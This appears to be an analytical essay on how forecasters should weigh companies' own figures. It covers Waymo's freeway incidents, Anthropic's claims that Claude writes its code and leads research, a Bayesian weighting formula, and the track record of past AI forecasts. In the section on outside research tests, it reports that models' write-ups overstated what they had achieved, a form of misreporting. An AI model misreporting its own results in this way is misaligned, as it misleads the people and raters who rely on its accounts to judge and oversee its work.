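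The definition of a crash is worth checking first. If a company counts crashes differently for its own cars than for the cars it compares them with, the result can change severalfold, and the difference often appears in the company's own fine print. It also helps to check how the company's other products score on the same measure. If a Tesla without FSD already looks three times as safe as the average car, the measure reflects something besides FSD.

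### What surface streets say about freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction area on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

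Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. Waymo described the latest episodes as "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a pattern that earlier fixes had failed to stop.

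Waymo's crash rates cover only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict them. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. IIHS also excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the study.

Good results on city streets are some evidence that a car can detect other vehicles and react in time. They are much weaker evidence of how it handles a lane closure at 65 mph, where a mistake is likely to be more serious. The largest share of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes came from intersections, and freeways have no ordinary intersections.

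A crash rate can also miss a hazard that hasn't yet led to a crash. Waymo says the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have appeared in its main statistics even if those had included freeways. The DMV was judging how the cars behaved near road workers and police, so it didn't need to wait for an injury.

Useful freeway statistics will take time to collect. If a fleet has no serious crashes in *n* million miles, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n* per million. Suppose human drivers have 0.1 serious crashes per million freeway miles. Waymo would have to drive about 30 million freeway miles without one to show that its rate was lower, and more if it had any. Until then, recall reports and the DMV's decisions are better evidence for a forecast about freeway service than the 82% figure from city streets.

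## Company estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research

Outsiders have no official data to compare with an AI lab's estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research. Regulators receive reports of driverless-car crashes, but nobody outside an AI lab receives regular records of how its researchers work.

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on these estimates, because faster research produces better models sooner, and those models can speed up research again. In an Anthropic survey, heavy users of its tools estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. The writer of a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan argued that if those answers were right, even the most aggressive published scenarios would have underestimated progress, but suspected that the answers were inflated.

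A lab can measure how much code its engineers produce, how much useful work each researcher gets done, or how fast its models improve. Forecasters need to know how fast models improve, but most published figures measure code. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought at the baseline pace. The policy states that this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity.

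### What Anthropic counts as code written by Claude

Anthropic's best-known figures come from its share-offering prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its amendments. The 2 November version, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reports that the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

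Anthropic can count code from its own records, so the totals are probably accurate, but they come only from the company. They measure the volume of code and leave out its quality, whether anyone still uses it, and how long people spent instructing Claude and checking its work.

The share also depends on which code counts. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic put Claude's share at over 80% of production code, or over 90% if scripts and experiments were included. A forecaster who plotted 80% for June and 90% for September might therefore mistake a change of definition for an increase in Claude's share. In its August risk report, Anthropic described the share only as a "large majority" of the code merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

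The volume figure has a similar problem. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before. If that figure also used 2024 as its baseline, output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second quarter and the third. Better models may explain some of the increase, but so could a different way of averaging. Suppose 95% of engineers produce 8 times as much code as in 2024, and the other 5%, who run large teams of AI agents, produce 750 times as much. Average output is then 45 times its 2024 level, although the typical engineer still produces 8 times as much.

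The two figures in the prospectus are also hard to reconcile. If people still wrote 10% of a volume that had grown 45-fold, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as the average engineer produced in total in 2024. For hand-written code to stay at that 2024 level, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. So Claude's true share may be well above 90%, or Anthropic may calculate the share from the number of contributions rather than their size. Either way, the remaining "human" share is a poor measure of how much work people still do.

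Other labs have used different measures. Google's *AI in software engineering at Google* reported in June 2024 that AI supplied half of the characters in the company's code. Google counted the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions as a share of all the characters they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. That October, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The difference must come mostly from the definition, since AI use almost certainly hadn't halved in four months.

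OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its engineers were merging 70% more pull requests each week with its coding agent, Codex. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which other people usually review before it is merged.

| Company and date | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2024 | Characters accepted from AI suggestions, as a share of those plus typed characters | 50% |
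| Google, October 2024 | New code generated by AI and accepted by engineers | Over 25% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Increase in merged pull requests per engineer | 70% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Production code written by Claude | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% |

The Google and OpenAI figures are too old to show how those labs compare with Anthropic now, but Google's can still be used to compare AI's share of new code with its effect on speed. In June 2025, when AI was writing over 30% of Google's new code, Pichai estimated that AI had made the company's engineering only about 10% faster.

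### Who decides that Claude "led" the work

Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research is closer to what forecasters want, but it requires much more judgement. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The figure depends heavily on what "led" means, and Campbell (2026) put the word in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

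Suppose a researcher asks Claude in two sentences to find out why a training run keeps failing. Claude runs 40 experiments overnight and proposes three explanations, and the researcher chooses one to pursue. Whether Claude or the researcher led this work depends on whether leading means doing most of the work or choosing the question and deciding what to believe.

Anthropic's own models supply the ratings, which makes sense when there are far too many work sessions for people to read. Anthropic has checked this kind of rating elsewhere. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, a model's labels agreed with automatic logs more than 90% of the time on whether a session had changed any code. Logs can settle that question because they record whether a file changed. To check a model's ratings of who led a project, someone would have to compare them with ratings from people who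 knew the work.

The rater is a version of Claude, so it might credit Claude too readily. The February estimate is some evidence against this. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led work, that estimate would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. It was under 1%, so the error rate in February was also under 1%, and a constant bias can't explain much of the 26%.

But the error rate may have changed. In February most work was probably easy to classify because people were clearly directing it. By August there would have been many more borderline sessions like the overnight experiments, and a slight bias towards Claude would affect all of them. Anthropic's rater may also have changed as the company released new models. The increase is therefore fairly good evidence that Claude took on much more of the work, but the 26% level is much less certain.

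Even a perfectly accurate rating would not measure how much faster the research went. If Claude took over 26% of the work that people used to lead, those people would be free to do other things. But Claude's share would also be 26% if people led as much work as before and Claude added 35 projects for every 100 of theirs (35 is 26% of 135). Researchers might never have thought those extra projects worth their time.

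### From more code to more software

Additional code speeds up research only if it passes review and goes into use, the resulting software does something useful, and that software eases whatever was holding the research back. Studies outside the labs suggest that much of the gain is lost at these steps.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. Changes written by AI were about 56% larger than the same developers' other changes, which suggests that they didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The AI-written changes were also as likely to be merged, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

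The company achieved this partly by having people check less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. If fewer human reviews let more subtle mistakes through, those mistakes might not lead to reversed changes until long after the study ended.

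Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Contributors it classed as "fleet operators" had fewer than 30% of their pull requests reviewed by another person, down from about 50% for the same class in early 2024. The review rate for other contributors' non-AI changes stayed near 80%.

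The paper found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, compared with Anthropic's 90%. These figures don't contradict each other, because 17% is a minimum that misses code developers paste in from a chatbot. A lab with unlimited access to its own best model will also use it more than most.

The gain shrinks more between code and finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September. At those rates, coding activity per release more than doubles. Some of the difference may be improvements that don't show up in release counts, such as better testing, and some projects may not yet have reached a release. But a forecaster who used coding activity to estimate the gain in finished software would have overestimated it by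 up to a factor of six.

These studies look at what developers produce, so they can't show how long the same job would have taken without AI. METR measured this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time, so they underestimated how long they had taken by about a third.

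The 2025 result is out of date because the tools have improved enormously, but the finding that skilled developers badly misjudged their own speed still matters. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. Many developers had also kept tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the follow-up likely underestimated the benefit.

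### From software to research progress

Anthropic's research staff estimated a much smaller gain than the eightfold rise in the company's code suggests. In a poll of 130 of them, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. TokenFeed, an anonymous news summary, reports that Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, and that the rise in code almost certainly overstated it. In August the company estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than 2. Anthropic published these three figures within a few months, and they could all be right because they measure different things: the amount of code, staff's estimates of their own output, and the speed of research.

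Simple arithmetic shows how a huge increase in code can lead to a modest gain in research. Suppose coding takes up a fraction *s* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. If each project still needs the same amount of code, the researcher gets through projects faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding 45 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
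|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.91 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

If a researcher spends half the day coding, making the coding 45 times as fast rather than 8 times as fast adds only about 10% to their overall speed. The other half of the day goes into choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and working out what the results mean.

The formula is incomplete, though. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what an eightfold rise in code implies for researchers' speed. A commenter on his post points out that if projects always needed the same amount of code, a researcher who spends half their time coding could at most double their code output. Anthropic's code output grew far more than that, so its staff must be writing much more code per project. The extra code must be worth something, since they choose to write it, but probably less per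 line than the code they would have written anyway. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the code figures alone can't settle that disagreement.

Experiments also need computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, labour, including work by AI, would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the speed of research with the same computing power. If computing power also doubled, labour would only have to double. A forecaster who sees faster progress therefore can't tell how much AI contributed without knowing how much computing power the lab added.

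### Tests of whether models can do research alone

Two outside tests examined the part of research that code figures leave out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

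*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are thin evidence of how often agents fail, since agents that succeeded half the time would fail both a quarter of the time. The researchers may also have judged the work harshly because they knew a better answer.

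Neither test contradicts Anthropic's 26%. Epoch and Kirgis et al. tested whether models could complete a project and reach a new, sound result without a researcher's guidance. Anthropic's figure covers all kinds of research and development, including routine tasks, and people still supervise the work. Claude could lead a quarter of that work without inventing any important methods. A lab could also move twice as fast if people supplied every idea and AI tested them sooner. Epoch's test also used only one method, and Fable 5 is older than Anthropic's current models.

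In Epoch's test, the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. This matters for the company's estimate because a rating model may give an agent too much credit if it relies on what the agent wrote about its own work. Nobody would notice unless a person checked the experiments.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by taking difficult points in real research sessions and comparing Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, but describes success both as picking a better step and as matching the human's judgement. A model that only copied a good researcher would score well on matching but badly on picking a better step. The 64% also applies only to hard decisions, where the researcher was more likely to have gone wrong.

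### Why the figures still deserve attention

People who work at a lab know things that no benchmark can measure, such as which experiments they would have skipped a year ago. This makes surveys of them worth reading, but their value depends on how they are done. Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February 2026 risk report to support its argument that its model could not automate research, not to promote the model. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey results provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the model look slightly less capable. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

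METR's later work inside Anthropic supports a large speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase was due to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR accepts no payment for such work, though labs give it access to models. METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

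AI's share of the acceleration is still in dispute. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. He argues that a lab with more productive researchers would buy more computing power for them to use, and that counting this separately brings AI's share below 50%. In his model, if labour and computing power grew in proportion, labour would account for 55% of the 80%, or 44% of the acceleration. A forecaster should count the added computing power separately even if AI prompted the extra spending, because money and chips may run short while the models keep improving.

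Anthropic also takes on legal risk by reporting the code counts in a securities filing, although the filing's cover page states that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. The company has a strong motive to show that its research is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", with AI improving AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

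Anthropic's wording on progress as a whole changed quickly. In the first version, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not identify those models or say when it expected the speed-up.

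Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration deserves more weight than the announcement, because it was against the company's interest to give investors a reason to doubt its ability to monitor its own work. The admission also shows that an honest internal estimate can be too low because it is out of date.

### Data that would make the figures checkable

Labs could make these figures much more useful without revealing how they train their models:

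- **Code.** They could publish the counting rule and keep it fixed, give the median engineer's output as well as the average, and report how much of the code is still in use six months later.
- **AI-led work.** They could have people who know the projects rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, then publish how often the two disagree. Rerating the February sample with the August model would show whether a change of rater had affected the trend.
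- **Computing power.** They could report the growth in computing power used for research experiments, separately from the power used to train and run finished models. Anthropic already lists the allocation of computing power among its three proposed measures.
- **Model quality.** They could test successive models in the same way and publish the whole series, including models they never release.

Labs have begun to publish their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to write code or solve problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. A lab can't easily make such a curve look better by changing which code it counts as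 written by AI. But the curve leaves out gains from the later training, and forecasters can't compare the levels of two labs' curves unless both labs test their models on the same text.

Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor its measures, with inside access similar to what METR already has. People without a stake in the company's figures could then check them, even if the public never sees the records.

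The most informative evidence would come from an experiment that only a lab can run. The lab could randomly assign some research projects to use last year's models and the rest to use the newest ones, give each project the same computing budget, and have judges rate the results without knowing which models were used. It would have to accept slower work on some projects, which is a disadvantage when competing with rivals, and the developers METR studied have shown how reluctant people are to give up AI tools.

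## Calculating how far a company figure should move a forecast

A likelihood ratio is enough for a yes-or-no claim, such as whether a system can do a certain job. Most company claims are numerical, so a forecaster who expected 60 and reads 80 also has to decide how many points to move the forecast. That depends on how sure the forecaster was beforehand, how much companies usually overstate such figures, and how much chance affects the measurement.

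### The weighting formula

Treat the reported figure as a sum of three parts:

*r* = *θ* + *b* + *ε*.

Here *r* is the reported figure and *θ* is the true value, meaning the number that the forecaster's question is about. That might be the score a careful outsider would get with a standard setup. The bias in this particular report is *b*, and *ε* is chance error, which averages zero. The forecaster then has to supply five numbers:

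- *μ* and *τ*: the forecaster's estimate of the true value before seeing the report, and the standard deviation of that estimate.
- *β* and *ω*: the average reporting bias in figures of this kind, and the standard deviation of individual reports' biases around that average.
- *σ*: the standard deviation of the chance error.

If the true value, the bias and the chance error are independent and normally distributed, the best new estimate is

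*μ* + *w*(*r* − *β* − *μ*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *ω*² + *σ*²).

The evidential weight *w* is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior, bias and noise variances. It comes from averaging two estimates of the true value. The prior estimate *μ* has variance *τ*², and the corrected report *r* − *β* has variance *ω*² + *σ*². The most accurate average weights each estimate by 1 divided by its variance, so the report's share is

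[1/(*ω*² + *σ*²)] / [1/*τ*² + 1/(*ω*² + *σ*²)],

which simplifies to *w*. The new estimate has a standard deviation of *τ*√(1 − *w*).

A forecaster can correct for a company's average bias by subtracting it from the reported figure, so a company that always exaggerated by exactly 20 points would be as informative as an honest one. The more the bias varies around that average, the less weight the figure should get, because the forecaster doesn't know how much to subtract.

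### A rerunnable score and a company-only figure

Suppose a forecaster's prior is 60 ± 10, where the number after ± is a standard deviation, and a company reports 80.

| | Rerunnable score | Company-only figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (*β* ± *ω*) | 1 ± 2 | 5 ± 10 |
| Noise (*σ*) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Weight (*w*) | 100/110.25 = 0.91 | 100/206.25 = 0.48 |
| Corrected report minus prior | 79 − 60 = 19 | 75 − 60 = 15 |
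| New estimate | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 67.3 ± 7.2 |

The same report moves the forecaster's estimate by 17 points in one case and 7 in the other. Most of that difference comes from the spread of the bias. Raising only the average bias of the rerunnable score from 1 to 5 would lower the estimate from 77.2 to 73.6, while raising only the spread from 2 to 10 would lower it to 69.2.

### Which inputs are measurements

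Noise is the easiest input to measure. Epoch AI's standard errors on GPQA Diamond are 2 to 3 points. After OpenAI changed some of its published scores for Astra, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quoted a company spokesperson as saying that most evaluations vary "within a few percentage points" depending on the model checkpoint, scaffold and run.

For the rerunnable score, the average bias of 1 is close to the average gap that Epoch AI found between companies' GPQA scores and its own. The spread of 2 is a judgement. The eight gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, which is less than we would expect from Epoch's measurement error alone, so the data are consistent with a bias that doesn't vary at all. But Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs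 and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. With a bias of 1 ± 2, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

Both bias numbers for the company-only figure come from models that outsiders could test, so applying them to a figure that nobody can check is a judgement. The 194 matched scores that SPAR published have an average gap of 5 points, and the confidence interval implies that individual gaps vary by about 11. Removing the chance error in both testers' scores leaves a spread of about 10.

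The prior is also a judgement, but forecasters can compare it with their past errors. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for the four benchmarks with percentage scores were off by 7, 20, 13 and 1 points, a root-mean-square error of 12. A prior of ±10 for a score a year ahead is therefore slightly overconfident. Individual respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well on the benchmark questions. Epoch AI reports that their 80% ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time on those questions, but only 58% of the time on company revenues.

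### When a report is too surprising

With normal distributions, the weight on a company's figure stays the same however surprising the figure is. That is unrealistic if companies' figures are usually sound but occasionally badly wrong, because a very surprising figure is then more likely to be one of the wrong ones.

Suppose 95% of rerunnable scores have a bias of 1 ± 2 and the other 5% have a bias of 15 ± 10, perhaps because the company tested a different model from the one on sale. If the company reports 80, the chance that the score belongs to the second group rises from 5% to 16%, and the estimate of the model's ability is 75 instead of 77. If it reports 95, that chance rises to 73%, and the estimate is again about 75. The extra 15 points barely change the estimate, but they are a good reason to wait for an independent rerun.

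This correction can make a forecast worse when the prior is too narrow. A forecaster who was wrongly confident that a model would score about 60 will treat an accurate report of 95 as a probable mistake.

The formula can also be used to assess claims that one model beats another. If two companies' scores each have a bias of 1 ± 2 and noise of 2.5, the average biases cancel and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 4.5. A forecaster with no prior opinion would then give the leading model about a 75% chance of being better if it leads by 3 points, and about a 99% chance if it leads by 10. This fits Chan's advice that large gaps between models are informative, while methodological differences and selective reporting can outweigh small ones.

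### Five reports from one company

A company often publishes several figures that point the same way. These figures usually share a bias, because the same people chose the setup and had the same reasons to want a good result, so they confirm each other less than they may seem to.

The average of *n* such reports has variance *ω*² + *σ*²/*n* around the true value plus the average bias, and only the noise term, *σ*²/*n*, shrinks as *n* grows. In the company-only case, one report leaves an uncertainty of 7.18 points, five leave 7.09, and an unlimited number would leave 7.07. Five reports from companies with unrelated biases would leave 4.2.

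Statisticians express this with the correlation between the reports' errors, *ρ* = *ω*²/(*ω*² + *σ*²), which is 0.94 here. Together, *n* reports are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts whose judgements are equally correlated. Here the limit is 1.06, so a hundred reports from the company are worth little more than one.

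A news story that repeats the company's number adds no evidence, but readers often count it as if it did. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people double-counted information from a common source. It also says that AI makes the problem worse, because rewording a claim now takes almost no effort and readers can't easily see where the reworded version came from.

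Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing many imperfect signals instead of relying on one. This works only if the signals have different faults. One outside test with a bias of 0 ± 2 and noise of 2.5 would leave an uncertainty of 3 points, much less than would remain after any number of the company's own reports.

A shared bias also has an advantage, because checking one figure helps the forecaster correct the others. Suppose an outsider tests one of the company's five figures and finds it 8 points too high. If all five have the same bias, the forecaster's estimate of that bias changes from 5 ± 10 to 7.7 ± 3.3 points. Another figure of 80 from that company would then have a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.48, and would move the estimate from 60 to 70.5. This is a larger move than the same figure would have caused before the outsider found the exaggeration.

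### How bias changes a forecast date

Suppose a benchmark score is rising by 10 points a year and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach some threshold. If companies always overstate the score by 5 points, the reported trend has the right slope but is too high, so the true score crosses the threshold half a year later than the reported one.

A growing bias distorts the forecast more. If the reported score rises by 10 points a year and the threshold is 30 points away, the reported trend reaches it in three years. But if 3 of those 10 points come from growing exaggeration, the true score rises by only 7 a year and takes 30/7, or about 4.3 years. If the bias instead shrinks by 3 points a year, the true score rises by 13 a year and reaches the threshold in about 2.3 years.

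Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain that takes three years at the central rate could therefore take 2.5 to 3.7 years. The constant 5-point bias in the example above is smaller than this uncertainty about the trend, but the growing bias falls outside that range.

On an exponential trend, a constant bias takes the form of a constant factor. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. On such a trend, a figure twice the true value would make the forecast only about 3.5 months early.

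The same reasoning applies to coding uplift, which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes as the AI Futures Project's favourite way of predicting when coding will be fully automated. If both Anthropic surveys are accurate, the gain from AI rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months and, on that trend, would reach the milestone of 19 in another five. If employees overstated the gain twofold in both surveys, reaching 19 would take seven months. If they overstated it twofold only in the second, it would take ten. Forecasters who extrapolate a company-only figure should therefore worry most about what might have changed between reports.

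Switching sources partway through a series also changes the bias. The 2025 survey used OpenAI's 24% as the starting score on FrontierMath, but the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch's testing. Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. The mixed series rises about 17 points, while Epoch's scores alone rise 22, so the inflated starting score made the year's progress look about a quarter slower than it was.

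### Questions that company reports settle

Some forecasting questions are about the report itself, including several on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. One, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, can be settled by credible reports, including blog posts. Another, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, resolves to the "highest reported accuracy" on the benchmark's hardest problems at the end of 2026.

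When a question asks what a company will report, the forecaster should add the expected bias instead of subtracting it. Suppose the question is whether a company will report a score above 85%, and the forecaster expects a careful outside test to give 80 ± 5. The true score then has a 16% chance of being above 85. With the bias and noise assumed for rerunnable figures, the reported score will average 81 with a standard deviation of 5.9, so it has a 25% chance of exceeding 85. With the bias assumed for company-only figures, the chance is 50%. The forecaster then has to multiply this probability by the chance that the company would publish such a score, which depends on its disclosure incentives.

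When a forecasting question is about the highest reported score, luck also pushes the answer up. If three companies have equally good models and their rerunnable scores have unrelated biases, the highest of the three reported scores will be about 2.7 points above their average.

The rules can also exclude a report. The Tier 4 question counts only systems that work within realistic deployment constraints and have no unfair advantage over the human participants. If a company announced a record set with a very large computing budget, the organisers could decline to count it, as they did with o3's best-of-five result on SWE-bench Verified.

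It can also matter when a figure is read. OpenAI twice changed the score it gave for Fable 5.1 in its Astra launch post within about a day, so a question on whether that score was above 80% would have resolved as yes, then no, then yes again.

Forecasters did poorly on the 2025 questions about how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI made all three changes. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 respondents would have got by answering 50% every time. Epoch AI thinks respondents may have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report higher risks, but that their bigger mistake was underestimating how much models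 could help non-experts. Three questions are too few to show how well people predict companies' announcements in general.

### Whether past forecasts were too fast or too slow

Distrust of company figures usually leads forecasters to expect slower progress, so the accuracy of past forecasts bears on how much they should distrust those figures. Most of the scored forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, although the 2025 results were mixed.

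The longest test began in 2022, when a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four measures, and experts gave 24.6%. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, neither group did better than a simple extrapolation of current trends, though many of those questions concerned slow-moving subjects outside AI.

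| Forecast | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| 2025 survey median | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| 2025 survey median | 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks | 1.13 | About right |
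| 2025 survey median | 60% on OSWorld, a test of computer use | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Expert panel median, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too slow |

The last result arrived three days before Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey, with more than seven months of the year left.

AI progress has been slower than predicted in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that the measurable indicators had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By October 2026, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

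Forecasts for 2026 have been less accurate than those for 2025, and nearly all have underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of his fellow panellists expected. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

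Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 respondents to the 2025 survey, made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below 40 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

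Cotra later scored ten broader predictions (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, but AI agents were still far from being able to organise a wedding. She warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

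### Whether heavier discounts would have made forecasts worse

OpenAI's o3 announcement gives the most direct test. According to Epoch AI, FrontierMath forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30 points below the year's final result, and those made after it had a median about 10 points above. A shift three quarters as large would have been about right, while one less than half as large would have left a bigger error than the overreaction did. Ignoring OpenAI's score would have tripled the error, even though it was one of the most inflated scores that any lab has published. The comparison is imperfect because different people answered before and after the announcement.

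A fixed discount would also have made the survey's forecasts less accurate overall. The median forecasts for the four percentage-scored benchmarks missed by an average of 10.1 points. Subtracting 5 points from each would have improved the SWE-bench forecast but worsened the other three, raising the average miss to 12.6 points.

Still, these results don't show that companies' figures were accurate. Forecasts were too slow mainly because forecasters misjudged the rate of progress. Todd says he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's forecast was too low on a measure that METR produces, so trusting companies more would not have fixed it. A forecaster can subtract several points from a company's score and still expect rapid growth from the lower number.

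AI 2027 also made an error that more scepticism might have prevented. It overestimated how much AI would speed up software research, mainly because it started from an estimate for early 2025 that the AI Futures Project later judged too high. This speed-up is much harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score.

Todd thinks company leaders' own predictions were a little too optimistic. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The upper end of that range triples the wait, but dismissing the promises altogether would have been a larger mistake.

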